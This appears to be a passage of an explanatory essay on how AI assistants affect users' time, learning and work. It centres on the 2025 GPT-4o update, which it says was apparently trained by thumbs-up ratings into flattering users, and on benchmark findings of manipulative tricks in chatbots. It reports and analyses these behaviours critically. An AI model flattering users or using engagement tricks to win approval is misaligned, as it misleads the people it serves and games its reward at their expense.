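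3. An update to the model makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

Suppose the total reward for an answer is

R = (1 − w) × Q + w × U

Q is the rating from the other signals, U is the rating for user approval, and w is the weight of approval. In the example, a user shares a weak business plan and asks for an opinion. The ratings in the table are invented.

| Answer | Q | U | Reward if w is 0.2 | Reward if w is 0.6 |
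|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaws | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Praises the plan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

Training rewards the honest answer when approval has a small weight, but it rewards praise once that weight, w, passes 0.5. After many such updates, the model flatters people in general, although no developer asked for that. Removing approval altogether would also discard useful information, because a thumbs-down often means that something did go wrong.

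Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version praised users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

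Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before the launch that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But none of the formal tests measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, so the company launched it. The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model that had learned to win approval would do well on those measures.

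OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

This is the company's own early account, and it does not separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. Experiments make the explanation more believable. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. They also ran experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their lives with a model. Participants who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the answers higher and were more willing to use the model again, so both ratings and return visits would have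 rewarded flattery.

### What has changed since

OpenAI promised to test each model for flattery before launch and to treat behavior problems as a reason to delay the launch, even when users rate the model well. In August 2025 it reported that GPT-5 gave flattering replies to less than 6 percent of prompts designed to elicit them, compared with 14.5 percent for GPT-4o. Later that year it classified emotional reliance on AI as a safety risk and trained its default model to discourage exclusive attachment to ChatGPT, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*.

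OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. A month later, it reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…" at the end of answers, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Such teasers can get users to send another message whether or not they need anything more. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 to make it less flattering for people on the free plan and the cheap Go plan, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The main model for Plus and Pro subscribers did not change. OpenAI was still correcting flattery 18 months after it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, so the problem is evidently hard to fix permanently.

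In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the app is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. The company also began suggesting breaks during long sessions.

This is a better aim than maximizing use, but it has two weaknesses. First, a user who came to answer 160 emails can answer them all even if 60 of them were not worth her time. Second, OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but Cheng's participants were also more willing to return to a model that flattered them. OpenAI wrote that it was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, but did not explain what they would be.

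### Loneliness and dependence

The largest experiment on chatbots and loneliness came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in 2025. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

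By the end of the study, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time with other people. Nobody in the study went without the chatbot, so these changes may have had other causes. The comparisons between groups are more reliable. People who talked about personal topics ended up a little lonelier than those who could choose any topic, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice seemed better than text for people who used the chatbot briefly, but the advantage faded among heavy users.

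The best-known finding is that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for how participants had felt at the start. But participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum. A bad month could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot, so the finding does not show that long use causes loneliness. Average use was about five minutes a day, so the study is also weak evidence about people who chat for hours.

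OpenAI's researchers analyzed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small group of users accounted for most of the emotional ones. If chatbots harm mainly those users, an average over all users might not show it, so a developer would have to study that group separately.

### When users hand over their judgment

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* found severe risks to users' beliefs, such as Claude confirming a conspiracy theory, in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. It found severe risks to their value judgments in 1 in 2,100 and to their actions in 1 in 6,000. Milder cases were much more common, at roughly 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. At a rate of 1 in 1,300, a million conversations a day would still include about 770 with severe risks to users' beliefs.

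These figures are counts of risky conversations, not of proven harm. A language model classified the conversations, and the researchers could not see what users did afterward unless users mentioned it. Some users returned to say they regretted sending a message that Claude had written for them.

Users tended to rate risky conversations highly, but ratings fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted on Claude's words or adopted its judgment of another person. This supports Anderson and colleagues' proposal to question users again later. Follow-up questions would still miss some harms, because people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly.

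Risky conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell why. Claude may have changed, or people may have begun to bring it more personal problems.

### Learning less while getting more done

Unlike a washing machine, an assistant that does someone's thinking might make that person worse at something they are likely to need. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in four 90-minute math sessions with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. After a teacher reviewed the topic, some classes practiced with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, some with a version designed as a tutor, and some with only their books and notes. Then everyone took an exam without help.

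| Practice method | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

Students with the plain chatbot often just asked for the answer, and they did not realize they had learned less. The tutor gave hints instead. It also had the correct solutions and a teacher-provided list of common mistakes, while the plain chatbot was wrong about half the time, so the hints may not account for the whole difference in learning. Still, both versions ran on the same model, so design choices can prevent the loss.

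Adults can also learn less when they use an assistant. In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers, mostly junior, to complete a task with a programming library they did not know. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 percent on a quiz afterward, and those without one scored 67 percent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Within that group, developers who asked for explanations did much better on the quiz than those who had the assistant do the work, though they may already have been more eager to learn.

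AI can also save time while improving learning. Gregory Kestin and colleagues taught 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in a well-run class with group exercises. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in a median of 49 minutes instead of an hour. The instructors had designed the tutor to take students through each problem step by step.

People may also lose skills they already have. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the centers introduced AI, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. Afterward, they did so in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences between patients or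 a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

How much a lost skill matters depends on whether the person will need it without the machine. Few people regret that they can't sew their own clothes, but the Turkish students needed the math for their exam, and a doctor needs to be able to find growths when the software fails. The reliance rule in Claude's constitution fits this evidence well, but an assistant often can't tell from a single request whether the user wants to learn.

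### Testing whether models support human agency

*HumanAgencyBench*, the test that takes points off when an assistant makes important decisions for users, covers six kinds of behavior, including asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation and keeping social boundaries. It ran 3,000 simulated requests through 20 models in 2025 and found low to moderate support for users' agency. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding attempts to steer users' values. More capable models did not consistently do better, so developers probably cannot count on general progress to solve the problem.

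*DarkBench* (2025), by Esben Kran and colleagues, tested 14 models for manipulation, using 660 prompts meant to draw out tricks such as favoring the developer's own products or acting like a friend to keep the user talking. On average, 48 percent of the conversations contained such a trick.

Both tests used other language models as judges, and people disagree about some of the behavior the tests penalize. One judge may see a warm answer to a lonely user as a trick, while another sees it as kindness. Most of the models tested are also out of date. OpenAI has since published its own test scenarios for the Model Spec and reports that its newer models follow the Spec better, although the comparison slightly favors them because older models are judged by rules written later. None of these tests measures whether real users end up with more control over their time.

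### What the companies earn from

OpenAI argues that subscriptions align its interests with its users', since people who get real help will keep paying. A flat fee gives a company little reason to encourage pointless use. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each answer costs the company 1 cent. If she asks 300 questions, the company keeps $17, and if she asks 1,500, it keeps $5. The company earns most from subscribers who value the assistant enough to keep it but use it sparingly. It also earns from those who forget to cancel or have become too dependent to leave.

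Software developers usually pay for AI models by the volume of text. Releasebot lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra at $5 per million output tokens (fragments of words). At a fixed price per token, the company selling the model earns twice as much when an agent writes twice as much, whether or not the extra text is useful. Competition limits how much the company can gain this way, because customers can switch to a model that does the same work with fewer tokens. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.2 partly as needing fewer tokens.

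Advertising gives companies a stronger reason to prolong conversations, because each additional answer is another chance to show an ad. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States on ChatGPT's free and Go plans. It promised that ads would not influence answers and that it would not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. The next month, Anthropic announced that Claude would stay ad-free, arguing that ads would reward engagement even when the most helpful conversation is a short one. The argument is sound, though Anthropic was also promoting its product against a competitor.

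Commissions can affect what an assistant recommends. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting American users buy from some stores inside ChatGPT. Merchants paid a fee on each sale, which OpenAI said would not affect how products were ranked. But the fee could still affect whether the assistant suggests buying something at all. If someone asks about a leaking dishwasher, the company earns a fee when she buys a new one and nothing when she replaces a rubber seal.

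There is no good public evidence that ads or commissions have changed ChatGPT's answers. The October 2026 update to reduce flattery went to users on the two plans where OpenAI had announced ads, which does not fit the simple view that advertising makes an assistant more ingratiating. But outsiders would find a gradual change hard to detect, because the companies hold the data on how long conversations last and what people buy.

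### Assistants that start tasks unprompted

Some assistants no longer wait for a request. OpenAI introduced Pulse in September 2025, first for subscribers to its most expensive personal plan. Pulse researches topics overnight, using the user's past chats, as well as her calendar and email if she allows it, and presents the results in the morning. OpenAI designed it to stop after a few items instead of offering an endless feed. Meta was training chatbots to send follow-up messages to people who had recently talked to them, in order to bring users back, according to documents that Business Insider reported on in July 2025.

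An unprompted suggestion can save someone from missing a deadline, but reading it takes time. Reading five suggestions every morning, at two minutes each, takes 70 minutes a week, not counting the time to act on them. For the woman with the email assistant, that would use up more than half of the two hours a week she had saved.

OpenAI's 2025 Spec required models to agree with the user on which tasks they may take on, what side effects those tasks may have, and when to stop and ask. If a user wants her inbox cleaned up, for example, the model should show her the newsletters before unsubscribing and archive old promotions instead of deleting them. These rules mostly protect people from unwanted actions. They don't stop a model from writing a harmless draft that she never asked for and then has to read. Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 version made the rule on side effects a default that users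 can override.

### Does anyone measure what people do with the time?

No major developer appears to publish a regular measure of what its users do with the time they save. OpenAI has published estimates of the time saved based on surveys of workers, and Anthropic has published estimates based on Claude conversations. Neither shows whether a user went home earlier, took on more work or spent the time checking the AI's output.

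In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers about their work with Claude. They reported spending somewhat less time on most kinds of tasks and producing considerably more. They also estimated that nobody would otherwise have done 27 percent of the work they did with Claude, such as building convenient tools and running exploratory experiments. People responded similarly to washing machines by washing more clothes. Much of the extra work with Claude may have been worthwhile, but the survey relied on employees' own estimates, and people who build an AI system are probably more eager than most to find new uses for it.

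## What happens when everyone's assistant saves time at once?

An assistant can save its user time and still leave everyone worse off, because other people have to read what it helps her write. Suppose each person on a large team sends 10 updates a week, each to five colleagues, and so receives 50. An update takes 6 minutes to write and 2 minutes to read. If assistants cut the writing time to 2 minutes and everyone starts sending twice as many updates, each person spends 20 fewer minutes a week writing but 100 more minutes reading.

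| Minutes per person per week | Writing | Reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistants | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| Assistants, same number of updates | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Assistants, twice as many updates | 40 | 200 | 240 |

If only one person had an assistant, she could send 20 updates and spend only 140 minutes a week. Once everyone has one, she spends 240 minutes, and giving hers up would not help, because she would still have to read what the others send. The extra updates may be worth reading, but their senders have little reason to check. Each update now takes its sender 2 minutes and its readers 10 minutes in total, and economists call the burden on the readers an externality.

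Assistants can also raise the standard that everyone has to meet, as with the two rivals for a job who used a faster tool to prepare twice as thoroughly. Fortune (2026) argues that employers also raise the standard when they turn the time AI saves into higher output targets. Its evidence is a survey by the software company GoTo and a research firm, in which employees said AI saved them more than two hours a day. That figure is probably too high, since Danish chatbot users estimated that they saved 25 minutes on the days they used one.

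### Job applications that anyone can write

The best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers around the world apply with a written proposal and a price. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) covers about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, which drew 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. The table compares jobs posted before and after the release of ChatGPT.

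| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Minutes spent on an application | 1.47 | 1.08 |
| Words in a proposal | 89 | 111 |
| Applications the employer considered | About 12 | About 17 |
| An application's chance of winning (before = 1) | 1 | 0.45 |
| Share of jobs that led to a hire (before = 1) | 1 | 0.97 |

Each application took about a quarter less time, but applicants together spent roughly 68 minutes applying for each job, up from 43. This comparison is approximate, because the site did not record usable times for every application and the later times come only from 2024. The extra applications did not lead employers to fill more jobs.

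AI was probably not the only cause of the increase in applications. The number of people applying rose by 46 percent and the number of jobs fell by 17 percent, while the average person sent only 23 percent more applications. AI may have attracted newcomers by making applications easier to write, but people may also have wanted freelance work for other reasons.

Employers also lost a way of telling applicants apart. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on whether the applicant had read the job post and responded to it. Near-copies of a person's other proposals got no credit for tailoring. Before ChatGPT, raising the score by one standard deviation improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because people who spent longer on an application tended to score higher and were also more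 likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A tailored proposal was therefore what economists call a signal, an action that reveals something about a person because it takes effort and is easier for able people.

In April 2023, the site introduced a tool that writes proposals. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for those from before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written proposals, the ones that took longer tended to score lower. By 2024, a score one standard deviation higher was worth only about $15 to employers, and high scores no longer predicted good work.

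To estimate how this could change who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT:

1. They assumed that applicants chose their prices and effort sensibly, given how often similar applications had won.
2. From those choices, they inferred each applicant's ability and how costly the job would be for that person.
3. From employers' choices, they inferred how much employers would pay for ability.
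4. They simulated the same market without written proposals, so that employers could judge people only by price and by visible facts such as ratings and country.

In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Able workers tended to need higher pay, so they lost out when competition depended more on price. Ratings and other visible facts were a poor substitute for proposals, since they accounted for only about 3 percent of the differences in ability.

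Average pay fell by 5 percent. Workers as a group were 4 percent worse off, even though they no longer spent any time writing. Employers gained slightly, because lower pay more than made up for weaker hires. The total loss was only about 1 percent, so the main effect was to move work from more able people to less able ones.

These results come from a model of an extreme case in which proposals are useless to employers. In the real market of 2024, proposals still had some influence. But the data end before AI agents that can find and apply for jobs unaided became common, so the market may have since moved closer to the extreme.

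An individual applicant can still gain from the tool. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same website and found that applicants with access to the tool wrote better-tailored letters and got more responses from employers. This is consistent with the losses in the simulation, because an applicant who gets ahead takes the job from someone else. *Labor market signals* (2026), however, found that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, without leading to more interviews. Most of the improvement was in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters.

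### Low-quality work passed to colleagues

People can also use AI to hand unfinished work to someone else. In *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) gave the name "workslop" to AI-generated work that looks complete but does not get the task done. In their survey of 1,150 full-time American employees, 40 percent said they had received some in the past month. The estimated cost was $186 a month per employee, and about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These two figures agree only if the $186 applies just to the 40 percent who received workslop.

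Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, points out that people also sent each other bad work before AI, and that those who produce it with AI might have done just as badly without it. The survey covered unhelpful AI work but not helpful AI work, so it could not measure any benefit. Respondents also had to guess whether AI was involved. About 10 percent said a colleague seemed more capable or trustworthy after sending them workslop, which suggests that some of them answered carelessly.

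Much of the lost time may be work that has moved from one person to another. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"*, recipients spent an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes on each case, about 20 minutes more than the sender would have needed to do the work. If the sender used the saved time well, the company lost those 20 minutes plus whatever the sender spent producing the bad version, though the recipient still lost nearly two hours. BetterUp, which ran the survey with a Stanford laboratory, sells coaching to companies that want to fix such problems.

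*Workslop*, a fuller analysis, covers 962 desk workers. Thirty-eight percent had received workslop, and they lost about 3.4 hours a month to it. The paper appears to use much of the same survey, so it is not independent confirmation. The loss averages about 18 minutes a week across all the workers. Danish chatbot users thought they saved about an hour a week, so if both estimates held for the same workers, workslop would cancel a little under a third of the gain.

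BetterUp later extended the survey to Canada and Britain, and 44 percent of Canadian desk workers said they had received workslop in the past month. Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Zapier, which found that 58 percent of AI users spend at least three hours a week correcting AI output. This figure includes time spent correcting output they generated themselves, so it does not measure how much work people pass on to others.

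For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft employees what they considered good and bad practice when colleagues use AI. Of the roughly 990 whose answers they analyzed, 18.9 percent complained that colleagues sent AI output and left recipients to check, cut or redo it. The question didn't cover how often this happened, but employees raised the problem without being prompted about workslop. Some particularly disliked the label "AI-generated, please verify," because it openly leaves the checking to the reader.

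### Could assistants save readers time too?

Readers can have assistants too. If the team's assistants condensed each update so that it took 30 seconds to read, everyone could send 20 a week and spend 90 minutes on writing and reading, down from the original 160. They would still save time until each person was sending about 35 a week.

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader case for this kind of gain. It starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that transaction costs shape how companies and markets work. These costs include finding prices, negotiating and checking that people keep their promises, and much of the cost is human time. An AI agent can compare thousands of options and negotiate with many sellers at once, without getting tired or giving in to finish sooner. It could start bargaining over a summer rental a year and a half ahead, or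 screen out advertising and posts designed mainly to hold attention.

Agents could also make it practical to use better methods for matching people. Some methods work well only if everyone ranks many options, which few people have the patience to do. An agent could build the ranking from a conversation with its user. Agents could also ask awkward questions under rules both sides had accepted in advance, so a job applicant could learn about maternity leave without the employer finding out she had asked.

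Shahidi and colleagues expect congestion too. For example, if job applicants' agents send many more customized letters, employers have more to screen and find it harder to choose well. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare, or design their pages to influence agents. The economists reason from theory, do not measure the total effect, and leave open what it would be.

An employer's assistant can read 63 proposals in seconds, but if every applicant's assistant has tailored the letter equally well, the employer can no longer tell from the letters who made an effort. The employer needs new information, perhaps from an interview. AI may help there too, since Shahidi and colleagues cite a study in which job seekers did better after being interviewed by an AI than by a person.

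Assistants can also spare people some interruptions. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), participants judged imagined work situations, and using AI made them less inclined to ask colleagues for help. Fewer requests would save the colleagues time, but people also get to know each other by asking for help. The experiment measured intentions, not how often people asked.

### Limits, fees and proof of effort

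One user's assistant can limit only the messages it sends itself, but a website or an employer can limit how many everyone sends it. One way is to charge a fee, which makes senders consider the time they take from other people. Shahidi and colleagues expect some platforms to charge for each post. The internet company Cloudflare already lets website owners charge AI systems for each visit to their pages, but visiting a page is too different from applying for a job to show how applicants would respond to a fee.

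A limit on applications has been better tested. In an experiment that the economists John Horton and Shoshana Vasserman reported in 2021, an online labor market stopped accepting applications for some jobs after they had received a certain number, though employers could choose to reopen the jobs to more. Applications fell by about 11 percent, with no clear effect on the chance of a hire or the quality of the match. The experiment took place before ChatGPT, when there were fewer applications to turn away.

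Fees need careful design. If 63 applicants each paid $1, they would pay a total of $63 for a job worth about $108. A 10-cent fee would total only $6.30, but it might not deter anyone. Fees are also harder on poorer applicants, and the largest group of workers on Freelancer.com is in India. But unlike wasted time, the money is not lost, and the website could return it to people who apply sparingly.

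Another approach is to verify effort. On Freelancer.com, the time someone spent on an application still predicted good work after ChatGPT came out, but employers could not see that time. The website could show it to them, but applicants would soon learn to leave the page open while they did something else. Checking identity is easier. One organization scans people's irises to confirm that each account belongs to a different person, which can stop someone from posing as hundreds of applicants but does not show that anyone made an effort. A live interview or a short paid trial is harder to fake, but it takes the employer's time.

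### Workplace rules and laws

Colleagues can agree on rules more easily than strangers can. In 63.6 percent of answers to the Microsoft survey, people said senders should read and check AI-assisted work before passing it on. In 11.9 percent, they said senders should disclose that they had used AI. Choudhuri and colleagues note from earlier research that people tend to trust a colleague less after learning that AI was involved. This makes a disclosure rule hard to keep, because senders who follow it may lose trust that others keep.

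Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026), in *Why People Create AI "Workslop"*, report that employees who felt competent and in control of their AI tools were half as likely to create workslop. Trust within a team was associated with 61 percent less workslop. They recommend training, clear expectations and an end to vague orders to use AI everywhere. But these are correlations from a survey, and well-run teams may have both more trust and less bad work. Two of the three writers also work for BetterUp.

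Some governments have given employees a right to disconnect. Since 2017, France has required larger companies to negotiate with their staff over the use of digital tools outside working hours. In 2024, Australia gave employees the right to refuse unreasonable contact after work. Such laws can help people who fear looking slow next to colleagues who answer at night. But they do not limit how many messages arrive during the day, and there is little good evidence on whether they have reduced the total number of messages.

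Laws that shorten working hours have a longer record, and most studies of them, including ones from Japan and France, found that the affected workers became more satisfied. A legal limit can stop colleagues from competing to stay latest, but they could still send each other more to read during working hours. In the team with 20 updates each, writing and reading would still take 240 minutes, leaving less time for everything else in a shorter week. Freelancers would get little protection from either kind of law, and an applicant who stopped work at five would still be competing with people in other countries whose agents apply all night.
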